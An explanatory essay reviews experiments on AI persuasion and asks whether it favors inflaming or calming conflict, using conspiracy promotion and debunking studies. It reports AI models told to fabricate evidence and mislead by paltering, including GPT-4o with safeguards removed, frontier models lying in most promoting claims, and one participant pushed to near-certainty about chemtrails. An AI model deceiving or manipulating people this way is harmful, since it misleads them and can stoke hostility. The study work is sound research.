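# Does AI-powered persuasion favor inflaming conflict over reducing it?

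## The claim that AI persuasion favors conflict, and how to test it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, feel or do. It mostly involves the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In early experiments, people read a paragraph written by a model. In most of the recent ones, they argue with the model in a live text conversation, and it responds to their objections.

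AI persuasion can inflame conflict or reduce it, and people who study it disagree about which use suits it better. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business article *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the sociologist Robb Willer warned that artificial agents could flood social media during the 2026 midterm elections and drive Americans further apart. Beth Barnes made a more general case in a 2021 essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*. Ideologies already compete for followers, and those that push hardest to spread tend to grow. Better persuasion, Barnes argued, would strengthen that selection and make it matter less whether an idea is true. More hopefully, Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) reports that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought an AI had made the argument, because they saw it as more objective.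 Both mediators and propagandists could use that openness.

If the pessimists are right, AI persuasion is offense-dominant, meaning that with equal effort and technology, people can raise conflict more than they can lower it.

### How persuasive the systems are now

The question would matter little if AI persuaded poorly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. In three of the four, each participant rated agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A web platform matched participants at random with an AI, a human, or a control chatbot that discussed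 a non-political topic, and nobody told them which. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by supplying information.

The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. Some were the top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another 56 were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. These debaters voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old transcripts.

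| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

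Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to debater-length messages at debater speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 conditions, human and AI together, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are a small sample, and the data don't show why more claims work better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that suits the listener, or the sheer number may make the case look strong.

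It is less clear how much of this holds outside the experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the humans' effect. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI persuasion in the broad sense somewhere between the median human and the median professional, because its visible effects in the world are much smaller than the experiments would suggest. Linch is also skeptical of the fourth experiment, in which the AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, because participants were giving away parts of a £1 bonus, which may be weak evidence about larger gifts. This objection is fair but applies with less force to the results on attitudes, though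 those came from people the researchers had paid to sit through the conversation.

None of the four experiments compared inflaming people with calming them. They establish that these systems are more persuasive in text than the best available human persuaders, an advantage that helps both users who want to inflame conflict and users who want to reduce it. The mechanism doesn't obviously favor either use, since a model can produce a long list of grievances or of reasons for patience.

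### An idea from the study of war

Offense-dominance is a concept from international relations. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic statement of it in 1978, arguing that when attacking is easier than defending, states have more reason to fear one another and more temptation to strike early. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann later measured the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attack to beat $1 million of defense, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage. In AI policy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the concept to AI tools that help both attackers and defenders, on the reasoning that harms become rarer and milder as the balance moves toward defense.

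*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out two things that a single ratio leaves out. First, a balance is defined only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so "AI favors offense" means nothing until someone specifies all three. Second, the balance can change as both sides invest more. The paper writes the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and examines what happens when A and D grow together.

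Their simplest case is a search for flaws in software. There are N flaws, both sides search at random, and the attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender has not found it as well. The expected number of exploitable flaws is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute this reversal to a few conditions. The two that matter most here are that the defender must be able to cover every point of attack and that full coverage of a point must stop the attack there.

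Persuasion may meet the coverage condition, since a well-funded team could in principle talk to everyone in a town. It probably fails the condition that fixes last. A software flaw stays fixed after a patch, but a person who had a calming conversation on Monday can have an inflaming one on Tuesday. So there is no general reason to expect cheap AI on both sides to lead to either calm or conflict.

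### Two teams in one town

Suppose the adults in a town have split into two camps over which of its two high schools to close. Two teams arrive with the same AI model and the same budget, and each has a year, one to inflame the conflict and the other to calm it. They can spend the budget on chatbot conversations, posts, advertisements or anything else the model can help with. A pollster measures hostility between the camps before and after.

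H(a, c) is the change in average hostility when the inflaming team spends a and the calming team spends c. Persuasion is offense-dominant in this town at spending level e if H(e, e) is greater than zero. Since both teams have equal money and technology, any advantage has to come from how people respond to the two kinds of message and how the messages spread. Which team has the advantage may differ between small and large values of e, as it does with software flaws.

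The pollster has to decide which of several easily confused things to measure. Issue polarization is the distance between the camps' positions on the schools. Affective polarization, called partisan animosity when the camps are political parties, is how much they dislike and distrust each other. Antidemocratic attitudes include support for political violence and for breaking the rules to win, for instance by closing polling stations in the other camp's streets. Violent acts are a separate thing to measure, and are far rarer than approval of violence. A resident may also hold a false belief, such as that the other camp rigged the school board's vote, whether or not they hate anyone.

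In practice, these outcomes do not always go together. *Polarization, Democracy, and Political Violence in the United States* (Kleinfeld, 2023) reviewed a decade of research and found that American voters agree on policy more than they think. For example, a majority of Democrats and four in ten Republicans support a federal database to track gun sales. Yet they still dislike each other. Laboratory treatments that reduced this dislike did not markedly change people's willingness to back a candidate from their own party who suppressed votes. Dislike had also been rising for decades, at similar levels in both parties, while political violence rose sharply only in 2016 and came overwhelmingly from the right.

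Kleinfeld's explanation is that emotions change by degrees, while most behavior is a choice among a few options. A voter who warms to the other party by 20% still chooses between two parties and usually picks the same one. In this account, violence depends heavily on leaders who give aggressive people a target and a sense of permission. The calming team could therefore reduce dislike without reducing the risk of a riot. Most of the available experiments measure dislike, so much of the argument has to rely on it, even though it is an imperfect proxy for conflict.

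### Thermometers, standard deviations and d

Researchers usually measure partisan animosity with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people how they feel about the other side, from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They often flip the scale so that a higher number means more animosity. Interviewed in *Challenge Yields Experimental Interventions to Strengthen U.S. Democracy* (Hendrix, 2022), the sociologist Jan Voelkel took 70 as a plausible level of partisan animosity and called a 10-point drop quite substantial.

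How large 10 points is depends on how much people differ to begin with. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread. Suppose animosity in the town averages 70 with an SD of 20, and that residents who talked to the calming team's chatbot average 60 while similar residents who did not still average 70. The effect size d is the difference divided by the SD:

d = (70 − 60) / 20 = 0.5

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated resident is less hostile than about 69% of untreated residents. The same 10 points would give d = 1 in a town where the SD was 10. Researchers use d to compare studies that use different scales.

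Comparing the two teams this way may make calming look more powerful because a resident who starts at 70 on the scale can rise by only 30 points but can fall by 70. Hackenburg and colleagues met a similar problem with policy attitudes. The AI outperformed humans by 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was low and by 3.7 among those whose agreement was already high. The researchers suspected that part of this gap arose because the second group had less room to rise. A fair test has to use people who start near the middle of the scale or correct for the limits at its ends.

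### Why truth and peace are separate questions

"Inflaming" and "calming" refer here only to a message's effect on hostility, so the calming team is not necessarily the honest one. Suppose a reporter proves that officials from one camp quietly moved repair money away from the other camp's school. The report is accurate, but it makes the town furious. Now suppose someone invents a story that the officials have apologized and paid the money back, and people calm down because they believe it.

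The distinction matters because the best-known argument for optimism about persuasion concerns truth. In his 2017 essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", which Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines as a weapon inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict than for another. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch lands as hard as a good person's. So is rhetoric, which worked for Martin Luther King and for Hitler. Logic is asymmetric because, done right, "it can only prove things that are true." Alexander set demanding conditions for such debate: both people must want the conversation, respect each other and stick to the subject, and there should be no audience keeping score. He also conceded that it is slow and does not scale.

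A private conversation with a chatbot meets several of those conditions, and it does scale. It fails another when the model is instructed to win, because then only the person is open to changing their mind. There is little evidence that truth has an advantage in these conversations. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the right answer made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer, and being right made no difference when the model stated an answer without a conversation. Those questions had provably correct answers, which should give truth more of an advantage than it would have in a quarrel over schools. In the political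 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' suspicion that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was wrong.

Even a strong truth advantage would help the calming team only where the facts are calming, as they often are. Willer told Hendrix that partisans' support for political violence is about 10 on a 100-point scale, while their rivals guess about 40, and that people lower their own support when they learn the real figure. Kleinfeld likewise lists false beliefs about the other party among the main sources of dislike. In cases like these, telling the truth also reduces conflict. But when the other camp really did divert the money, the truth helps the inflaming team. So how much a truth advantage favors peace depends on how often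 people think worse of their opponents than the opponents deserve.

Hostility toward political opponents is sometimes deserved. Hendrix introduces the interview by saying that animosity toward fascists is good, and that bad feeling toward a group that wants to take away your vote is natural. Kleinfeld reports that some philanthropists regard polarization as a by-product of change toward a more just world. MediaWell's *Vicious, Hateful, and Divisive Partisans* argues that researchers should distinguish democratic from antidemocratic attitudes instead of treating all partisan animosity as alike. A calming team paid by the officials who moved the money would be doing harm. We can still ask whether inflaming conflict is easier than reducing it without deciding which is right, but a finding of offense-dominance would not by itself show that less hostility is always better.

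### The argument in six premises

The claim that AI persuasion favors conflict combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, calming messages might be more persuasive per conversation and still lose because nobody passes them on. A later section, on modeling the contest, combines the parts in one formula. The separate claims are listed below.

1. Force: one inflaming contact raises hostility more than one comparable calming contact lowers it. An experiment would refute this if it gave similar people inflaming and calming conversations of the same length with the same model, and calming moved them at least as far. The nearest existing tests have AI argue for and against conspiracy theories, and they measure belief, not hostility.

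2. Persistence: more of the inflaming effect remains after weeks or months. Follow-up surveys would refute it by showing that both effects fade at the same rate, or that calm lasts longer. Much depends on this one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on policy attitudes lost about six-sevenths of its size within months, and a team whose effects last twice as long needs roughly half as many conversations to hold the town in place.

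3. Spread: people and ranking algorithms pass inflaming messages on to more people. The premise fails if calm messages travel as far on real platforms, or if the extra reach of angry ones goes mostly to people who were angry already and do not become angrier.

4. Access: the residents who matter most will read an inflaming message and ignore a calming one. Paid experiments can hardly test this, because they buy everyone's attention. What would count against it is a field trial in which hostile people took up an offer of calming conversation about as readily as they take up outrage.

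5. Means and motive: people who inflame can lie, impersonate neighbors and skip asking for consent, while people who calm usually cannot or will not, and more actors stand to gain money or votes from anger. The part about motive drops the assumption of equal budgets, so it concerns who wins in the world and goes beyond offense-dominance in the strict sense. The premise would fail if the forbidden methods added nothing and peacemakers turned out to match the effort of those who inflame. There is an early result on lying from Hackenburg and a partly different team. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), they told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is a weak test of what a bold liar could do. In the same work, the set-ups that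 persuaded best also made more false claims: 29.7% of their claims were inaccurate, against 16.0% on average.

6. AI's own contribution: AI widens these gaps and does not merely inherit them. Anger may have had the advantage in the age of pamphlets too, and then a finding that it still has one would show nothing about AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the same point about hacking, where the useful question is whether and how AI shifts the balance. The premise fails if inflaming outperforms calming by no more with AI than with human persuaders. It could even fail in the other direction. Rumor has always been cheap, whereas patient conversation takes somebody's time, and Barnes identified personalized time as the main bottleneck on persuasion. A technology that makes such conversation nearly free might do more for the calming team. There is also the possibility,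 raised in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), that language models add very little, because advertisers, campaigns and governments have been refining persuasion for generations. The results against canvassers and champion debaters have weakened that argument as far as skill in text goes. They have not touched it on reach, where the old industries already have an audience and a chatbot still has to find one.

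## Talking people into and out of conspiracy beliefs

The best-matched evidence on the force premise comes from experiments in which an AI model argues for a conspiracy theory with some people and against it with others. A conspiracy theory claims that people secretly worked together, usually to do harm, so it tends to give believers someone to blame. If residents of the divided town came to believe that the other camp had rigged the school board's vote, they would have a new reason to hate their neighbors.

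### Arguing with believers

Psychologists long doubted that evidence could do much against conspiracy beliefs, which they usually explained as satisfying needs that facts don't, such as the need to feel in control or unique. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the rebuttals were too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and different believers rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal doesn't address the evidence that most of them find convincing. A language model can answer the points that a particular person raises.

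In the first of the two main experiments, 774 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. Everyone in the analysis started above 50. Participants then chatted with the model for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. For 60% of them, the model had the person's reasons and rating, along with instructions to argue against the theory. The others, the control group, talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

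Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the control group. After the conversation, 27% of them rated the theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. These point differences are a better guide than the standardized effect of 1.15 standard deviations, which is inflated because the researchers excluded everyone who started below 50 and so narrowed the range of starting scores. A second experiment with slightly different wording found a reduction of 12.3 points, and a smaller experiment with less attentive respondents found a reduction of 11.0.

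The reduction had not measurably shrunk when the researchers asked again ten days and two months later. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-ups had gone back to their old rating, the average reduction would still have been 12.7 points. Persuasion on policy seems to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. One possible reason is that people hear new arguments about policy every week, while someone who has learned that a favorite piece of evidence is false may hear nothing new in its defense.

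Belief fell less among people with a lot invested in their theory, but it still fell by 5.8 points among those who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on human subjects. The model did not reduce belief in those, but there were too few such cases to show much more.

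Follow-up work suggests that debunking works mainly because of the arguments, and that the messenger matters less. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people, and most of the changes made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that debunking works even when participants think the AI is a human.

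Debunkers may also be able to act early. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested conversations with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when theories about it were still forming. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched. Speed can matter a great deal. In 2020, after rumors that 5G towers were spreading the coronavirus, arsonists made scores of attacks on telecommunications equipment in Europe and North America (Uko, 2026).

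### The correction to the 2024 data

*Science*, which published the 2024 article, attached an expression of concern to it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two problems that the authors had reported. The published analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the article described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

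Costello, Pennycook and Rand have since released corrected data. The September 2026 version of their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, keeps 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second after screening. The main analyses use 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original article. The abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction lasted two months. The point estimates may therefore shift a little, but the finding looks safe. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist outside the team, told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

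### The same people, pushed both ways

Evidence that AI can debunk conspiracy beliefs doesn't show whether it can promote them equally well, which has to be measured in the same way. The 2024 article identified this as a key open question. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examined it in four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

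Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood between 25 and 75. Undecided people can move in either direction, so the researchers could randomly assign each of them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. If the researchers had instead tested debunking on believers and promotion on skeptics, a difference in results might have come from other differences between the two groups rather than from the arguments. The study had no control group, because people in earlier experiments who chatted about something unrelated had barely changed their belief.

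Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model was allowed to invent evidence both when promoting conspiracy theories and when debunking them. The 1,092 participants started with an average belief of 55. Promoting raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.0). The data are compatible with a small advantage for either side but make a large one unlikely.

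Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people and the standard public version of GPT-4o. The model's safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for the conspiracy, which it did in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Promoting the conspiracy raised belief by 11.9 points, and debunking it lowered belief by 12.9. One participant started with a belief rating of 49 for the claim that the government uses chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control behavior. The model supplied fabricated evidence, the participant started writing about the need to "stand up to people in power", and the rating rose to 99.

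The average shifts don't show that debunking and promoting worked differently. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting moved 7% that far. Promoting more often produced small increases in belief, as if it had persuaded many people that there might be something in the theory. The pattern appeared again in Study 4. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in larger and more consequential changes of mind.

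Part of the gap could come from the limits of the scale, since a participant who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40. Even if the scale explains none of the gap, moving one person in fourteen by 40 points in a conversation of about five minutes might still be enough for someone who wants to inflame conflict, because a riot can happen without most of a town taking part.

Participants in the first two studies also liked the promoting model better. In Study 1 they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their general trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after promotion. A plausible explanation is that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model agreed with them and the debunking model contradicted them. Yet when Costello and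 colleagues pooled all four studies and kept only the conversations in which the model had followed its instructions, the ratings favored debunking by 0.23 standard deviations, and trust slightly favored it too. For both results to hold, participants in the later studies must have strongly preferred the debunking model. The paper does not explain the reversal, and its discussion section still presents promotion as the better-liked side. Neither result is reliable enough to support strong conclusions.

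The main drawback of studying undecided people is that it leaves out believers and skeptics, who also matter. Someone trying to inflame conflict might want to harden people who already believe a conspiracy theory, or to plant a suspicion in people who find it absurd. There is good evidence that debunking works on believers, but the four studies include no equivalent test of promoting conspiracy theories to firm skeptics, and the paper lists both groups as subjects for future work. Among undecided people, political identification did not reliably predict who moved. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, so a trusting public would not obviously favor either inflaming conflict or reducing it. Frequent users of AI were harder to move.

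### How well corrections work

It would have been unethical to leave participants believing a conspiracy theory that an AI had just talked them into, so those in the promoting condition read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood it. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

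The correction left belief lower than it had been before the experiment. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 below. The participant who had reached 99 on chemtrails finished at 10. If corrections worked this well everywhere, they would greatly help people trying to reduce conflict, because the effects of inflammatory persuasion would last only until somebody answered it.

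But conditions were about as favorable to the correction as they could be. It arrived within minutes, participants were told that the first model had probably lied, and the correcting model could rebut the exact claims the first had made. Someone who meets a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory outside an experiment gets none of these advantages and may not even suspect a problem. Jones and colleagues gave people a series of conversations with an AI adviser about reasoning questions. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they learned to follow a consistently accurate adviser more often than a consistently wrong one (67% of the time against 21%). Without those answers they did not learn this, and the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

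The experiments also fully tested only one order, in which a model promoted a theory and another model then rebutted it. None of the four studies tested promotion after debunking, so whoever speaks last may simply have the advantage. In Study 4, people who had been through debunking also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking held. But that conversation corrected false claims and did not try to win people back to the theory.

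The premise that persuasion persists has also been tested only for debunking, whose effects can last for two months. The researchers immediately corrected the conspiracy beliefs they had promoted, so it is unknown how long those beliefs would have lasted.

### When the model may use only true claims

In Study 3, the researchers withdrew the ordinary GPT-4o's permission to invent evidence and told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. Promoting conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not statistically different from its effect in the first two studies.

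The model could evidently identify doubtful claims. When another AI system with web access checked its statements, 5.9% of the claims in promoting conversations were false, compared with 22.8% in Study 2. In debunking conversations, the share had been only 4.5% in Study 2 and barely changed. The same rule therefore restricted promoting much more than debunking, as one would expect when 91% of the theories participants named were false.

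The constraint worked in two ways. In about 15% of the promoting conversations, the model did not argue for the theory. Often it started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, the model argued for the theory but raised belief by only roughly 7.6 points, 64% of the effect in Study 2. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the model argued against the theory. But by a rough calculation from their figures, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the drop.

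When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model was willing to argue either side, truthful debunking beat truthful promoting by 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that came within 0.1 points of zero. Study 3 also had no preregistration of its own, and the researchers label all of its results exploratory. The advantage for truth is probably real, but most of the striking headline contrast comes from the model not following its instructions.

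The remaining promoting effect came mostly from paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. A paltering model in the town might tell a resident that the chair of the school board owns land near one of the schools, that the board moved its vote forward by a week, and that two members had dinner the night before. All of this could be true, but the model would leave out that the land is worthless, that a holiday forced the change of date, and that the two members are married. Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. Paltering was common even when the model was free to lie. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, where a fact-checker would find little to flag, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2.

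Promotion therefore does not get most of its force from lies. That fits the earlier result from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, where telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues in all, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%. But where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

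The most effective instruction in that study was to supply facts and evidence. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of checkable claims explained about half of the explainable variation in persuasiveness between models. A model instructed to produce more claims probably runs out of well-supported ones and then makes less well-supported ones.

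If that reading is right, how much a truth constraint helps people trying to calm a conflict depends on how many true claims each side can make. Someone arguing that the moon landing was real has a great many, while someone arguing that it was faked has few, which may be why the 2024 debunking model could be both persuasive and almost perfectly accurate. In a dispute over which school to close, both camps have plenty of true grievances, so a truth constraint might barely hinder people trying to inflame it. The constraint also affects only people who use a model that has it. According to Oxford's summary, the same training methods could turn even modest open-source models, which anyone can modify, into highly persuasive agents.

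### Four newer models with permission to lie

Study 4 replaced GPT-4o with four of the most advanced models at the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each of the 1,272 participants talked to one of them. The models kept their developers' ordinary safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. Three of the four complied in most conversations, and they shifted people's beliefs considerably more than GPT-4o had.

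| Model | Promoting raised belief by (points) | Debunking lowered belief by (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o (Study 2) | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint (Study 3) | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
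| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Claude was somewhat better at promoting conspiracy beliefs and Gemini at debunking them, but across the three models in Study 4, the two effects averaged about 20 points each. The newer models were more persuasive in both directions, so the balance between inflaming and calming stayed roughly the same, at least on belief. The comparison between studies is loose, since participants in Study 4 were younger than those in Studies 1 and 2 and had longer conversations. Claude also told the fewest lies of the three models and had the largest promoting effect, although three models are far too few to establish a pattern.

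GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the conspiracy theory in 62.5% of conversations when instructed to promote it, and openly refused in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. People who talked to it under these instructions ended up believing the theory 14.0 points less. A capable model can therefore behave as if it had a truth constraint even when its instructions don't include one. The other three models show that developers had not made this behavior standard. For the force premise, this means the balance depends partly on how developers design their models. But people who want to inflame conflict can choose among models, so one that refuses will stop them only if the alternatives are worse or harder to get.

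### Private belief and public posts

Persuasion matters more if the people persuaded go on to tell others. In Study 4, participants therefore wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Five AI models scored each post's stance on the theory without being told which conversation its author had had. Participants who rated the likelihood above 50 counted as willing to post.

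Debunking changed what people were willing to say publicly far more than promoting did. After debunking, the share who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share who would post in favor rose by less than 9 points, which was just short of statistical significance, and Gemini produced no detectable change. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted what people would post about three times as much as promoting did, even though the two had moved private belief almost equally. Debunking still had the larger effect on posting among people whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI was arguing.

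Costello and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that most people do not want to share false content and that doing so can damage their reputation. Somebody who now half believes the moon landing was staged may prefer to keep quiet about it, while somebody who has just learned why it was not can say so without that risk. They conclude that debunking might keep an advantage if bots that promote conspiracy theories compete with bots that debunk them, even if neither kind is better at changing minds.

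The evidence for that conclusion is indirect. For ethical reasons, participants didn't publish anything and only said what they would do. The paper cites research in which such intentions predicted real sharing fairly well. It also argues that participants were not just trying to please the researchers, since the same people readily changed their stated belief when the AI promoted a conspiracy theory. That is reasonable, but moving a slider toward a conspiracy theory is less embarrassing than putting one's name to a post about it, even an imaginary one.

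A bigger worry is that the sample was made up of undecided people, who are likely to be more cautious about posting than committed believers. A handful of believers can write a lot of posts. Even if the reluctance to share is real, sharing is only the first step in spread, and these experiments could not test what other users and ranking algorithms do with the posts that appear.

### From belief to hostility

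Everything so far concerns belief, while offense-dominance concerns conflict. One debunking experiment measured both. It appears in Rabb, Levontin and colleagues' *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism. The researchers recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue against it, mostly with facts and without scolding. A control group talked to the same model about working from home. Another group had the same neutral chat and then read a message saying that their belief was a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

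The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control group and by 9.3 points compared with the group that saw only the warning. The effect is close to that on ordinary conspiracy theories, which is impressive for ideas with centuries of prejudice behind them. The results are also some evidence that people weren't just saying what researchers wanted to hear, because participants in the warning group could guess what the researchers hoped for and still changed much less.

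Debunking changed hostility less than it changed belief. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how favorably they saw Jews, from 0 to 100. On average, debunking raised favorability by about one point, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Only 266 participants had started below 50, but among them favorability rose by 7.3 points compared with the control group. The researchers had planned in advance to check whether the effect depended on people's starting attitude, so the result did not come from searching through subgroups. This is encouraging for efforts to reduce conflict, because favorability rose among people who had viewed Jews unfavorably. By the researchers' preferred method, about half of the shifts in both belief and favorability remained a month later. A simpler comparison of the groups at that point still found a significant effect on belief but not on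 favorability.

The average result is a reason for caution about using belief as a measure of conflict. Most people who endorsed an antisemitic theory did not rate Jews unfavorably, so debunking it could remove little measured hostility among them. The same gap may exist when AI promotes a theory, since someone can come to suspect that the government hides aliens at Area 51 without becoming more hostile toward other people. There is some evidence that theories centered on a hated group do more harm. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment with 57 people in which exposure to the claim that Jews had stayed away from work on 9/11 increased prejudice against Jews. But no experiment here measured hostility after both promoting and debunking, so their nearly equal effects on belief may not extend to hostility.

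Beliefs about stolen elections are more closely tied to partisan conflict because they accuse the other side directly. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI debunk claims of fraud in the 2020 election for 1,802 Republicans who endorsed them. Belief fell whether the AI tailored its arguments to the person's information or to their values, and it fell most among the strongest election deniers. In cases like this, correcting a false belief also reduces a grievance against political opponents.

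Even so, successful debunking can leave people more inclined to quarrel. In the second of Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debunking increased participants' stated willingness to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who still believed it. It did not clearly reduce their intention to join protests in support of the theory, though few had planned to join one.

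## How easily hostility between partisans rises and falls

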